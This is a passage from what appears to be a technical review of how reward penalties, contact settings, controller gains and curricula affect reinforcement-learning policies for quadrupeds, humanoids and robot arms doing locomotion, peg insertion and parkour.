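Removing the energy penalty isn't a reliable fix, because quick little steps can come from too small a penalty as well as too large a one. Without the penalty, the A1 tapped its feet at high frequency at all three target speeds, which the researchers consider inefficient and unsuitable for real motors. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the same trade-off, in which low penalties on torque and joint speed led to unnatural motion and high ones led to standing.

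Their solution was a curriculum that multiplies the penalties by a factor that starts small and rises to 1, so the robot learns to move before it learns to move efficiently. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same method, starting from zero, because the robot otherwise learned to stand still. Like the torque-limit curriculum, this one works as a diagnostic. If the robot gradually stops walking as the penalties increase, the final penalty weights are too high.

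### When the robot never discovers walking

Lowering penalties doesn't always get a robot moving. *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions* (2021) describes a policy that controlled the whole robot directly and learned only to stand, even after the researchers cut the energy penalty to a tenth and adjusted other parts of the reward. The policy probably stood still because it had trouble finding a gait, not because the penalty on walking was too high.

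The PD controller can make standing still especially easy to learn. Reda and colleagues point out that a policy that outputs constant joint targets can hold a standing posture and collect the bonus for staying upright. In their simulated two-legged walker, they avoided this by starting early training episodes from a wider range of postures and restoring the usual starting posture later. If that change alone produces walking, the physics and the reward already allowed it.

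Accurate physical settings can keep a robot from learning to walk, too. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Saturn Lite, a 32-kilogram six-legged robot. Its waterproof joints have unusually high static friction, the resistance a motor must overcome before the joint starts to turn. In the lower leg, this friction was about 1 percent of the motor's peak torque, compared with 0.13 percent on the Unitree Go1, a quadruped. When training left out this friction, the real robot fell when it walked forward. When training included the measured friction, the simulated robot never started walking. The researchers suspect this was because the friction absorbed its early random movements.

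Randomizing the friction between zero and 1.2 times the measured value solved this. Some simulated robots could then move easily, and the resulting policy let the real robot walk and climb stairs. Here a *wider* range made the robot less cautious because it added easier conditions. Introducing the friction gradually also got the simulated robot walking, but the real one shook so badly that it had trouble standing.

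### Waiting, dragging feet and avoiding a jump

A robot that stands still may also be waiting. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewards a robot for being at a target location at the end of an episode instead of for following a speed command. Because moving incurred larger penalties than standing, the policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run. The researchers added a reward early in training for moving toward the target. A recording of the full episode would distinguish this behavior from over-caution, since an over-cautious robot wouldn't sprint at the end.

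A robot may drag its feet simply because lifting them takes energy and, on flat simulated ground, earns nothing extra unless the reward function includes a term for it. Many reward functions therefore include one. Huang, Xie and colleagues reward air time, penalize sliding feet, and penalize the robot for staying nearly still when commanded to move. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalizes the horizontal speed of any foot that presses on the ground with at least 1 newton. If adding such a term makes the robot lift its feet higher with the physics unchanged, it was dragging them because nothing in the reward favored lifting them.

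A robot rewarded for imitating a jump can learn not to jump. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking*, trained the G1 to copy a single recorded motion and adapt it, for instance by jumping farther. The robot earned a reward for being in the right place at a few selected moments, called keyframes, and a "local" reward at every step for matching the motion's joint angles and body shape. When all keyframes had equal weight, the policy learned to avoid jumping because that earned more local rewards.

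As an invented example, suppose a motion has ten keyframes worth 1 point each, three of which require a jump, and the local rewards add up to 10 points. A robot that stays on the ground earns 17. If it jumps, it earns 20 when it succeeds and 10 when it falls and the episode ends early. Early in training, with a success rate of 40 percent, jumping averages 14, which is less than staying on the ground. If the three jump keyframes are worth 5 points each, a successful jump earns 32 and the average rises to 18.8, so trying to jump becomes worthwhile.

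Huang, Wang and colleagues did much the same by giving more weight to some of the meaningful keyframes. The real G1 then succeeded in five of six attempts at the harder long jumps (0.4 and 1.2 meters) and five of six at the harder high jumps (0.3 and 0.4 meters). The researchers don't report how often it jumped with equal weights, and they also relaxed the termination conditions, so the new weights may not fully explain these results. A test that changed only the weights would show how much they contributed.

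The same training included friction coefficients as low as 0.1 and control delays of up to 100 milliseconds. About a fifth of the simulated floors had a coefficient below 0.3. So slippery floors and long delays don't necessarily stop a humanoid from jumping if the reward makes jumping worthwhile.

Success rates can hide this kind of over-cautious behavior. In simulation, the researchers counted an attempt as a success if the average position error of the robot's body parts stayed within 1 meter at every keyframe. On the harder targets, a policy trained only to repeat the original motion succeeded more often than the adaptive policy (81 percent versus 74 percent), but its average position error was 48 centimeters, compared with 10 for the adaptive policy.

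### One policy for several gaits

Combining several motions in one policy can blur them together. Huang, Xie and colleagues trained the G1 robot with an adversarial motion prior, a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's movements from recorded human ones. The policy earns more reward when its movements are harder to tell from the recordings. When the researchers trained a single prior on both walking and running recordings, the robot learned a shuffling gait somewhere between the two.

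With separate priors for walking and running, the gaits became distinct, and the speed-tracking score rose from 0.80 to 0.85. The shuffling robot still reached its target in 96 percent of simulated trials, compared with 99 percent for the better version. The researchers identified the shuffle by looking at the robot from the side and didn't measure foot clearance or air time.

Choosing the recording to match the commanded speed while keeping one prior didn't work. The robot took overly long strides at high speed and reached its target only 54 percent of the time. An engineer can check whether mixed data is causing a shuffle by training one policy on the running data alone, with the physics and other rewards unchanged.

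Fu and colleagues had a similar problem without using recorded motion. When they trained one A1 policy on randomly chosen speeds, it learned to walk and trot but not to bounce. A policy trained only at 1.5 meters per second did bounce, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each gait cycle. Both used the same kind of reward, so neither the energy penalty nor the ground explains the missing gait. The researchers then trained a new policy with their three single-speed policies as teachers, gradually reducing the teachers' influence. With this new policy, the real A1 switched smoothly between gaits as its commanded speed changed.

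## Whether strict contact settings make manipulation stiff or timid

When a robot arm plugs in a connector or threads a nut, the gap between the parts may be a fraction of a millimeter. Engineers make the simulated contact strict so that the policy can't push parts through each other in simulation or break them on the real robot. The worry is that strict contact will also make the arm stiff or keep it from pressing hard enough.

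### What sets the force of a contact

In the simplest contact model, two overlapping objects push each other apart like a spring:

F = k_c d

Here d is the penetration depth, which is how far one object has sunk into the other, and k_c is the contact stiffness. As with a foot on the ground, friction can resist sliding with a force of at most μF.

The arm has a spring of its own. Its controller is often a version of the PD controller that acts on the position of the hand instead of the joints:

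F = Kp (x_target − x) − Kd v

where x is the hand's position and v its velocity. A low Kp makes the arm compliant, meaning that it yields when something pushes it. If the policy sets the target a distance D behind a surface, the hand comes to rest where the two springs balance:

d = Kp D / (Kp + k_c)

Suppose the arm controller's stiffness, Kp, is 600 newtons per meter and the target is 2 centimeters behind the surface. With a contact stiffness of 100,000 newtons per meter, the hand presses with 11.9 newtons and sinks in by 0.12 millimeters. Making the contact ten times softer lowers the force only to 11.3 newtons, but the hand sinks in by 1.1 millimeters, which is enough to push a peg through the edge of a tight hole. Halving Kp roughly halves the force. The steady force therefore depends mostly on the arm's controller, while the contact stiffness mainly affects how far the hand sinks in.

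In an impact, by contrast, the peak force is about v√(m k_c) for a hand with effective mass m hitting a surface at speed v, ignoring the controller and any damping. For 1 kilogram at 5 centimeters per second, that is 16 newtons on the harder surface and 5 on the softer one. If the reward penalizes high forces, a policy trained on the harder surface may therefore learn to approach more slowly.

### Pressing too hard, touching too gently and moving rigidly

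If an arm presses too hard, parts slip in the gripper, jam or break. If it presses too gently, it never reaches the force the part needs and runs out of time. An engineer can measure the hand's stiffness, in newtons per meter, by pushing the hand and recording how far it moves.

Stiffness and timidity can occur separately. A rigid arm may touch a part very lightly if it knows exactly where the part is, and a compliant arm can press hard if its target is far behind the surface. An engineer can't tell from a failed insertion alone which problem occurred, and also needs the recorded forces.

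### Ignoring episodes with too much overlap

The overlap check from IndustReal, mentioned at the start, runs during training. For each episode, the program samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg, places them relative to the socket, and finds the nearest point on the socket's surface for each. Among the points that lie inside the socket's material, it takes the greatest distance to the surface as the penetration depth d. If d exceeds 1 millimeter, the learning algorithm leaves the episode's total reward out of the update. Otherwise it multiplies the total by

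w = 1 − tanh(d/ε)

where ε sets how quickly the weight falls. If ε were 1 millimeter, an overlap of 0.1 millimeters would keep 90 percent of the reward, and an overlap of 0.5 millimeters would keep 54 percent.

Tang and colleagues compared four versions of the training, each tested in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed:

| Training | Insertion success |
|---|---|
| No check | At most 40% |
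| Discard episodes above 1 mm | At most 40% |
| Weight episodes by depth | At most 40% |
| Discard and weight | 84.9 to 87.6% |

The full check gave better results whether the count included every insertion or only those with less than half a millimeter of overlap, so it didn't make the policy less skilled.

It's less clear why neither half of the check worked alone. Discarding alone gives full credit to an overlap of 0.9 millimeters, more than the 0.5 to 0.6 millimeters of clearance in these holes. Weighting alone keeps the worst episodes in the update with almost no reward, which may teach the policy to avoid the hole, whereas a discarded episode teaches it nothing about the hole. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

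On a real Franka Panda arm, the policies fully inserted pegs, gears and electrical plugs in 100 of 120 trials. They didn't avoid contact, and one searched the surface around a socket when its position estimate was off. Nearly all the failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole.

Another setting that did cause trouble was the extra friction and damping that simulators often include only to keep the calculation stable. Tang and colleagues' policies at first stopped well short of their targets on the real arm, and removing this arbitrary damping from the simulator partly solved the problem.

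### A simulator that was both too loose and too strict

A simulator can prevent objects from overlapping instead of penalizing overlap. *Midas* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a contact energy that rises steeply as two surfaces approach each other, and checks each object's path so that the object can't jump through a wall between time steps. The paper compares this simulator with Bullet, a widely used physics engine, by training a policy in each to lower a cylinder into a container with 5 millimeters of room on every side.

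After about 20 rounds of training, the policy trained in Midas succeeded in more than 90 percent of attempts and the one trained in Bullet in about 75 percent. After further training, the researchers tested each policy 200 times and recorded where the cylinder ended up. The cylinder must have overlapped the container in 95 percent of the positions recorded in Bullet and in none of those recorded in Midas. When they reduced the clearance to 1 millimeter, a new policy trained in Midas still succeeded 85 percent of the time.

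Bullet was also too strict because it keeps a 1-millimeter collision margin around objects, which the researchers could not change. When they tried to fit beams 5, 9 and 9.9 millimeters wide into a 10-millimeter notch, only the narrowest went in, although all three fit in reality and in Midas. No policy could have learned the other two insertions in Bullet. Widening the margin to stop the overlaps in the container task would have blocked even more legitimate insertions. All of these tests were in simulation, so they don't show how the policies would have done on a real robot.

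Recent work also favors accurate contact over harsh contact. *Mana* (2026), a system for using small articulated tools, had to simulate large forces on parts of 0.5 to 1 centimeter, which easily make simulated objects overlap. *Mana* repeated the physics engine's contact calculation more often at each step, used shorter time steps, and calibrated the simulated hand's forces against the real hand. *ConCent* (2026) adjusts the simulated shape of the contact surfaces. A real robot using this method inserted blocks into a shape sorter in 80 percent of 20 trials, compared with 20 to 50 percent for versions that lacked one or more of its components. *HydroShear* (Dang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) improved simulated touch. With its more faithful model of how a soft fingertip sensor stretches and slips, the success rate averaged 93 percent over four real tasks, compared with 58 to 61 percent for simpler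 models of the same effect.

### Giving the policy a force limit

Preventing overlap or limiting force in simulation doesn't stop a real arm from pressing too hard. IndustReal trained its policies with low controller gains that allowed at most 3 newtons of force, then used higher gains on the real robot that allowed 15 newtons or more. On the real robot, it also added each new movement command to the previous target instead of to the hand's actual position, so the target could keep moving away from a blocked hand. The policies had no force measurements, so they couldn't respond to the extra pressure.

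Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, put the limit in the reward and tell the policy what it is. If the contact force F exceeds a threshold F_th, the policy loses

β · max(0, |F| − F_th)

at that step. The weight β was 0.2 for inserting a peg and 0.05 for meshing a gear or threading a nut. During training, the threshold varied between 5 and 10 newtons from episode to episode. The policy receives the current threshold and a noisy measurement of the force, so an operator can later choose a different limit without retraining.

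The simulated robot's stiffness gain also varied, from 400 to 800 newtons per meter, as did the friction between the parts. The limit on the target's distance from the hand ranged from 1.6 to 2.5 centimeters, so the largest force the policy could command ranged from 6.4 to 20 newtons. To imitate friction in the arm's joints, the simulator subtracted a "dead zone" of up to 5 newtons from each commanded force. The policy didn't receive any of these values directly and had to adjust to the forces it sensed.

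The researchers tested FORGE on a real Franka arm against their own version of IndustReal and a baseline that had no force measurements, force penalty or varied dynamics. Each row covers 45 trials, in which the part's estimated position was off by up to 5 millimeters. The times are averages for successful trials.

| Task | Method | Success | Average force | Peak force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
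| Peg | FORGE | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N | 2.8 s |
| Peg | IndustReal | 82% | 9.5 N | 21.2 N | 3.4 s |
| Peg | Baseline | 64% | 11.8 N | 17.9 N | 2.4 s |
| Gear | FORGE | 98% | 8.0 N | 15.1 N | 3.1 s |
| Gear | IndustReal | 87% | 9.8 N | 20.5 N | 8.4 s |
| Gear | Baseline | 69% | 11.7 N | 18.3 N | 2.9 s |
| Nut | FORGE | 69% | 7.8 N | 14.5 N | 11.4 s |
| Nut | IndustReal | 36% | 12.6 N | 22.3 N | 22.3 s |
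| Nut | Baseline | 40% | 10.5 N | 17.3 N | 11.2 s |

FORGE used the least force in every task and was at least as successful as the baseline and IndustReal. It was slightly slower than the baseline but faster than IndustReal. Peak forces exceeded even the 10-newton maximum from training, so the limit wasn't a hard cap. The comparison with IndustReal isn't exact, because the researchers ran its policy 15 times a second instead of 60 and trained it with larger position errors.

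FORGE tested the effect of the force penalty by training policies without it and running them at two gains. At the lower gain, average forces were similar to those with the penalty, but success was only 64 percent for the peg and 82 percent for the gear. At the higher gain, forces rose, and success was 71 percent for the peg and 73 percent for the gear. Nuts always slipped out of the gripper. So the penalty made the robot more capable as well as gentler, which a softer controller alone couldn't do.

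Varying the dynamics had a less consistent effect. Without varied dynamics, success rose from 84 to 91 percent for the peg but fell from 98 to 87 percent for the gear and from 69 to 56 percent for the nut. Inserting the peg took 2.8 seconds with varied dynamics and 2.0 without, and the slower time could reflect mild hedging, which varied dynamics can cause. The other two tasks took about the same time either way. The benefit of varied dynamics was clearer when the researchers tested the peg at five gains. FORGE kept its contact forces low at all five, while IndustReal's rose with the gain.

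### A connector that needs 15 newtons

A force limit can make an arm too gentle to finish a task. Noseworthy and colleagues tested this with a snap-fit buckle that needs 15 newtons to close. In simulation, they gave the clips springs of varying stiffness and always set the limit above the force required, so the policy could learn the insertion. On the real robot, they started with a limit of 7.5 newtons, half the required force.

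The policy generally stayed within the force limit and failed to close the buckle. To detect such failures, FORGE trains the policy to output a number between 0 and 1 that predicts whether the task has succeeded, and penalizes wrong predictions. If time ran out without predicted success, the software raised the limit by 5 newtons and tried again. The buckle closed in all ten tests, nine times on the third attempt at 17.5 newtons and once on the second at 12.5. In two of the ten tests, the policy did not detect that the buckle had closed.

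Here the robot was timid because of the force limit the operator had chosen, and the operator could fix this by raising it. Training the policy only with a fixed limit of 7.5 newtons would have done little to teach it the final push, and raising the limit later might not have helped.

When the researchers started with a high threshold and also varied the starting position more widely, the buckle closed in only 6 of 10 trials. They attribute this to an unstable grip that let the part slip. The robot should press lightly until the buckle lines up with its socket and only then press hard, which a single threshold doesn't allow.

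### Changing the arm's stiffness during the task

Some systems let the robot change its compliance as it works. In *Variable Compliance Control for Robotic Peg-in-Hole Assembly*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) trained a policy that chooses where the hand should go and how strongly the controller corrects errors in position and force. They randomized the surface stiffness in simulation and gave the policy a desired insertion force between 0 and 10 newtons. On the real robot, the policy kept contact forces low while searching for the hole, then relied mostly on position control to push the peg in.

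Varied contact appears to have made this robot more adaptable. A policy trained only on the real robot inserted the peg in all 20 trials with a hard mounting. Its success rate fell to 70 percent when the researchers held the peg with a rubber band, and to 40 percent when they also added soft foam. The policy trained in simulation succeeded in 95, 100 and 100 percent of trials under the same three conditions. It had also trained for ten times as many steps, so the varied stiffness may not explain the whole difference.

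The researchers limited the policy to a range of controller gains around values they already knew. They observe that a narrow range speeds up learning but may not suit new surfaces, while a wide range suits more surfaces but makes learning harder. If the range is too narrow, the arm could stay stiff because the policy has no softer gain to choose.

*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Dynamic Compliance Tuning for Industrial Insertion* (Zhang, Tomizuka and Li, 2023) describes a system in which one network plans the movement and the contact force, and another adjusts the arm's stiffness to produce that force. Both networks were trained on simulated insertions with 0.3 millimeters of clearance. Across eight real tasks, some with clearances as small as 0.02 millimeters, the system succeeded in 70 of 80 trials, compared with 34 for an ordinary reinforcement learning policy from the same simulation.

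An optimistic simulator can make an arm too stiff, as it did in one recorded insertion. In the simulator, the peg didn't touch anything during the first step, so the system planned a force of zero and chose a stiffness above 800 newtons per meter. On the real robot, the peg hit the surface with a force of 33 newtons. The system then lowered the stiffness sharply to reach the next planned force of 4 newtons.

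The same problem affected a metal pin, which the robot inserted in only 7 of 10 trials because the high initial stiffness could trigger the arm's protective stop. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the force-planning network with ten real insertions of a different part, the pin's success rate rose to 100 percent. More realistic force plans solved the problem without any change to the network that sets the stiffness.

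### Precision insertion in 2026

Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *InsertAnything*, trained insertion policies entirely in simulation and tested them on a standard board with five hole shapes and four clearances, from 3 millimeters down to 0.02. The robot completed all 20 insertions. Each of the five policies had trained on one shape with 0.1 millimeters of clearance, so the tightest real holes had less clearance than any in training. Another policy, trained only on a hexagonal peg, succeeded in 152 of 160 trials across eight unfamiliar tasks, including USB plugs, gears and car-battery connectors.

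Like the system with adjustable stiffness, these policies transferred from a looser simulated hole to a tighter real one, so they didn't need to train in a hole tighter than the real one. A looser hole makes the skill easier to discover, as soft obstacles do in some parkour training.

The researchers also tested whether force sensing helps by comparing a policy that received fingertip forces with one that didn't. When the hole positions given to the robot were wrong by up to 3 millimeters, the policy with force measurements succeeded in 38 of 45 trials, compared with 31 for the other. Its average peak force was 2.65 newtons, compared with 3.08. With no added position error but the tightest clearance, it succeeded in 75 of 80 trials across four shapes, compared with 45 for the other policy. During training, the researchers varied friction, the controller's stiffness and the dead zone. In 30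 percent of episodes, they also set the force reading to zero so that the policy wouldn't depend on it completely.

During development, some policies seemed to avoid insertion altogether. They placed the peg beside the hole, at about the height of a fully inserted peg. The reward depended on the distance between points on the peg and their targets, and lowering the peg reduced that distance even outside the hole. A real robot can also put a peg down next to a hole, so this isn't an exploit in the sense used here, and stricter contact settings wouldn't have prevented it.

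Ma and colleagues raised simulated success on the hexagonal peg from nearly zero to 98 percent by changing the reward. They multiplied the reward for downward progress by exp(−κs), where s is the sideways distance from the target and κ is 100 per meter. This multiplier is 37 percent at 10 millimeters from the target and 90 percent at 1 millimeter. If the peg isn't round, it must also be within 1 degree of the right rotation, or the downward reward is zero. Training first with a shallower target and then with the full depth reached 97 percent even with the old reward, so the simulated contact already allowed the insertion.

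### Contact settings, gains and rewards as causes of stiffness

None of these experiments made only the simulated contact harsher and then measured how far the arm yields to a push. Such a test is hard to find, so there is no good direct evidence that harsher contact settings make manipulation stiff.

High controller gains are a more obvious explanation for stiffness, but they don't determine it either, because the policy can counteract its controller by moving the target. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) make this point about arms in *Tune to Learn*, as He and Nakamura did about humanoids. If the gain is 800 newtons per meter and the policy shifts the target by three quarters of every displacement, in the same direction, the hand yields as if the gain were 200. With a gain of 200, the policy can make the hand resist as if the gain were 800 by moving the target three times as far as the displacement,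 in the opposite direction.

To get stiff behavior from a compliant controller, they trained a policy while pushing the simulated arm at random, with a reward that fell sharply as the arm left its target. To get compliant behavior from a stiff controller, they made the reward fall more gently and penalized abrupt changes in the action. So harsh training conditions can produce a rigid arm, but here the cause was random pushes combined with a demand for accuracy, not the contact model.

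Controller gains matter more when the policy can't sense a contact or respond to it in time. FORGE's policy acts 15 times a second and its controller runs 1,000 times a second, so between policy actions the controller alone determines how the arm responds to a collision. IndustReal's policy had no force sensing, which is probably why its contact forces rose with the gains.

A simulated surface that is too hard, combined with a force penalty, could still make the arm approach too slowly. A simulated dead zone that is too large could have the opposite effect, because a policy that learns to overcome 5 newtons of friction may press too hard when controlling an arm with less.

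A strict torque limit can also interfere with learning. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) left torque limits out of the simulator because clipped torques made it harder for the policy to learn what its actions do, and enforced them only on the real robot. As with a sprinting quadruped, this risks teaching motions that need more torque than the arm can deliver.

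If a robot arm is too rigid, lowering the controller gains and retraining is a reasonable experiment. Bronars and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could succeed with every combination of gains they tried if they retuned other training settings to match. Stiff, heavily damped controllers transferred worse to the real robot, so lower gains may help even if high gains didn't make the arm rigid.

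## How parkour and acrobatics were trained by loosening constraints first

A robot gets no reward for almost climbing a solid box. A small hop leaves it where it was, so the reward doesn't steer the policy toward higher hops. Several teams have got around this by relaxing part of the simulation while the policy searches for a motion, then restoring the strict constraints before running the policy on a real robot.

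### Obstacles a robot can walk through

Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Parkour Learning*, trained two small quadrupeds, the Unitree A1 and Go1, to climb boxes, leap gaps, crawl under bars and tilt sideways through narrow slits. In the first stage of training, the robot could pass through the obstacles. The idea comes from direct collocation, a way of computing motions in which early solutions may break the laws of physics as long as the final one obeys them.

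Passing through an obstacle cost reward. The simulator tracked a set of points spread through the robot's body, and at every step it added this term to the reward:

r = −Σ (α₅ 1[p] + α₆ d(p)) vₓ

The sum runs over all the points. If a point p is inside an obstacle, 1[p] is 1 and d(p) is the distance from p to the obstacle's surface. Otherwise both are zero. The 1[p] term approximates the volume of the overlap and the d(p) term approximates its depth, with fixed weights α₅ and α₆ respectively. The researchers placed extra points around the hips and shoulders, which house the motors, so pushing those parts through an obstacle incurred a larger penalty.

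The last factor, vₓ, is the robot's forward speed. Without it, the robot could have reduced its penalty by moving through obstacles faster. Suppose overlapping an obstacle L meters thick adds a penalty of c per second. Crossing at speed v takes L/v seconds, so the total penalty is cL/v, and doubling the speed halves it. Multiplying the penalty rate by v makes the total cL at any speed, so the robot can lower it only by keeping more of its body out of the obstacle.

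This lets the policy improve in small steps. A robot that lifts its body 5 centimeters as it walks through a 40-centimeter box has fewer points inside the box, and those points are less deep, so it gets a higher reward than a robot that doesn't lift its body at all.

The obstacles also grew as the robot improved. Each simulated robot started with a difficulty score s of 0. If its average penetration reward over an episode was above a threshold, meaning that it had overlapped little, the score rose by 0.05. If not, it fell by 0.05. The score set the size of the next obstacle:

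size = (1 − s) × easiest + s × hardest

Boxes ranged from 20 to 45 centimeters and grew by 1.25 centimeters with each promotion. Gaps ranged from 20 to 80 centimeters and grew by 3 centimeters with each promotion. A robot needed at least 20 promotions to reach the hardest version.

When this stage had nearly converged, the researchers made the obstacles solid, dropped the penetration penalty and continued training. The remaining reward favored forward progress at about 1 meter per second, low energy use and staying upright. They also trained policies with solid obstacles from the start and compared the two sets of policies in simulation, on obstacles somewhat harder than those in training.

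| Skill | Solid throughout | Soft, then solid |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0% | 95% |
| Leap | 0% | 82% |
| Crawl | 93% | 100% |
| Tilt through a slit | 86% | 100% |

Policies trained only with solid obstacles learned to crawl and tilt but not to climb or leap, even when the researchers added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Policies trained with soft obstacles first could climb and leap when tested with solid ones, so both skills were physically possible, and training without the soft stage had failed to find them.

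The comparison may overstate the benefit of the softness, though. The rule for promoting robots depends on the penetration penalty, so removing the soft stage also removed the curriculum. Some of the benefit could have come from obstacles that grew gradually.

The skills carried over to hardware. Zhuang and colleagues trained one camera-based policy to imitate the specialist policies, and the real A1 climbed a 40-centimeter box and leapt a 60-centimeter gap in eight of ten trials each. They kept one strict setting on the robot to protect its motors, a torque cap of 25 newton-meters that the software enforced by limiting the joint targets.

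### Bigger jumps over solid obstacles

Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots*, used solid obstacles from the start. Their A1 jumped onto a 50-centimeter box, 10 centimeters higher than in the tests above, and across an 80-centimeter gap, 20 centimeters wider.

They also used a curriculum, but theirs depended on distance. A robot moved to a harder course if it got more than halfway along the current one, and to an easier course if it covered less than half the distance its commanded speed should have taken it. The main reward was

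r = min(v · d, v_command)

where v is the robot's velocity, d is the direction to the next waypoint on the course, and v · d is the robot's speed in that direction. Turning away from an obstacle therefore loses reward. When the researchers instead rewarded speed relative to the robot's own body, the robot walked around the hurdles, because it could turn aside and still be moving "forward."

That version walked around the hurdles but still covered 90 percent of the hurdle course, compared with 99 percent for the full method, so the distance score barely reflected the detours. On a course of high steps, which it couldn't walk around, it covered only 14 percent. The physics was the same in both versions, so harsh simulator settings don't explain the detours.

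The reward also doesn't penalize a robot for briefly exceeding its commanded speed. A 60-centimeter flight at a take-off angle of 45 degrees needs a horizontal speed of about 1.7 meters per second. A robot can cross a gap of that width at a lower speed because its legs can reach across part of it, but a reward that holds it near 1 meter per second may still discourage long leaps. The lack of a penalty could be one reason Cheng and colleagues got longer jumps, though neither team tested this.

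Soft obstacles are evidently not necessary for teaching an A1 to climb and leap. The zeros in the earlier table show only that solid obstacles blocked learning under one particular combination of reward and curriculum. The two projects also differed in how they described the terrain to the policy during training. Neither project tried soft obstacles in the Extreme Parkour setup, so they might have helped there too. Most likely, a policy needs some reward for partial progress, which it can get either from soft boxes or from a long series of solid ones that gradually become more difficult.

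Cheng and colleagues did add a restriction, a penalty for any foot that landed within 5 centimeters of an edge. This effectively widens a gap, because the robot has to take off 5 centimeters before it and land 5 centimeters past it. In simulation, the robot covered 98 percent of the courses with the penalty and 99 percent without it. But without the penalty, its feet landed near edges more than twice as often, and the real robot sometimes missed the edge and fell. The safety margin made the real robot more capable, although judged only by progress in simulation, it would have seemed worth removing.

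### Starting strong and getting weaker

Extra strength can help a policy find a motion, much as a soft obstacle can. In *Learning to Get Up*, Tao and colleagues rewarded a simulated human for raising its head and straightening its torso. Kneeling earns a good part of that reward. To stand up from there, the character has to push hard at the right moment, and a weak character that tries random torques barely moves. A strong one throws itself around and occasionally gets its head high enough to earn much more. The learning algorithm can then reinforce the actions that got it there.

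The character started with torque limits based on measurements of real people. Once its worst score over several test episodes passed a threshold, the limits dropped, and they kept dropping each time it passed again:

limit at stage i = βⁱ × starting limit

If β were 0.9, for example, the character would have 59 percent of its original strength after five reductions. Each reduction is small enough that the previous motion almost works, so the policy only has to adjust it. The policy also receives the current strength as an input. During training the limit varied slightly from episode to episode, which smoothed the transition between stages.

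Each stage could use up to 1.5 times as many training steps as the one before, within fixed bounds, and the schedule ended when a stage exceeded that allowance. Over ten runs, the final limit averaged less than 60 percent of the starting value. When the researchers fixed the limit at 40, 50 or 60 percent from the beginning, the character usually failed to learn to stand. As in Abdolhosseini's experiments, failure at a fixed limit didn't mean the motion was impossible.

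Each run tended to settle on one way of getting up and then refine it, so the final limit depended on which motion the strong character happened to find. Some runs ended between 40 and 60 percent and others above 70. A run that stalls at 70 percent therefore doesn't prove that getting up at 50 is impossible, because another motion may still work.

Penalties were a poor substitute for the schedule. An energy penalty had little effect on the motion, and a penalty on joint speed either had little effect or made training unstable, depending on its weight. Phasing in the penalties didn't clearly help either.

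### Flips with a correction policy

OmniXtreme, the system for flips and breakdancing on the Unitree G1 humanoid, learns to imitate motions accurately before it accounts for the real motors. Wang and colleagues first trained a separate expert for each recorded motion, then trained a single large network, the base policy, to reproduce the actions of all the experts. They kept randomization moderate at this stage because too much noise tends to make imitation less accurate.

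Next they froze the base policy and trained a small second network to correct it:

action = base action + correction

The correction policy was trained in a simulator with more realistic motors, with internal friction and torque limits that fell as joint speed rose. Many other settings also changed.

| Setting | Base policy | Correction policy |
|---|---|---|
| Error in starting joint angles | ±0.1 rad | ±0.15 rad |
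| Error in starting horizontal speed | ±0.5 m/s | ±0.75 m/s |
| Bounciness of contacts (restitution) | None | 0 to 0.5 |
| Steps in the floor | None | Up to 1 cm |
| Control delay | 0 to 15 ms | 5 to 10 ms |
| Torso tilt error that ends an episode | 0.8 rad | 1.2 rad |
| Torso height error that ends an episode | 25 cm | 37.5 cm |

Only some settings are harsher in the second column, which the paper calls "aggressive." The range of delays became narrower, the friction range and the random pushes stayed the same, and the termination conditions became more lenient. Most of the added difficulty came from worse starting positions and less even ground.

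Wang and colleagues also penalized hard braking. A motor's mechanical power is its torque times its speed, P = τω, which is negative when the motor slows a joint down. During a hard landing, the knee motors act as generators, and the resulting surge can trigger the robot's electrical protection. The penalty for each joint was

(max(−P − P₀, 0) / K)²

where P₀ is the braking power allowed for free and K is a scaling constant. If P₀ were 500 watts, a knee braking with 80 newton-meters at 10 radians per second would exceed it by 300 watts. The researchers applied the penalty mainly to the knees. Unlike an ordinary torque penalty, it costs the robot nothing during take-off, when the knee's power is positive.

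With the complete system, the real G1 succeeded in 143 of 157 trials, or 91 percent. A trial failed if someone had to intervene or a safety system stopped the robot.

| Skill | Motions | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | 7 | 53 of 55 |
| Handsprings | 5 | 31 of 35 |
| Acrobatics | 4 | 12 of 15 |
| Breakdancing | 5 | 19 of 22 |
| Martial arts | 3 | 28 of 30 |

The researchers also added the parts of the second stage one at a time and tested three of the skills on the robot:

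| Skill | Base policy | With motor limits | Plus wider randomization | Plus braking penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Unstable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Breakdancing | Unstable | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| Acrobatics | Failed | Unstable | Stopped by power protection | Stable |

Unlike flips, acrobatics worked only with all three additions. The researchers always added them in the same order, so the test can't show whether breakdancing needed the motor limits. The more lenient termination conditions were introduced with the wider randomization, so their separate effect is also unknown.

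These improvements barely showed in simulation. On the most difficult motions, the success rate rose from 95.2 percent with the base policy to 95.6 percent with the correction. The average error in joint position fell from 37.1 to 36.2 millimeters, so the stricter training didn't make the robot move more cautiously. A policy trained on all the motions at once with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded only 79 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to interference between motions, which leads a policy to learn a cautious average.

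Freezing the base policy may also matter. Huang and colleagues, who taught the G1 to adapt recorded jumps and racket strokes, likewise trained corrections on top of a frozen policy. When they kept training the original policy too, the simulated success rate fell from 87 to 78 percent and the motion became jerkier. They suspect that training both at once was too hard. In both systems, freezing the base at least prevents later training from overwriting a skill that was difficult to learn.

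### Humanoid parkour in 2026

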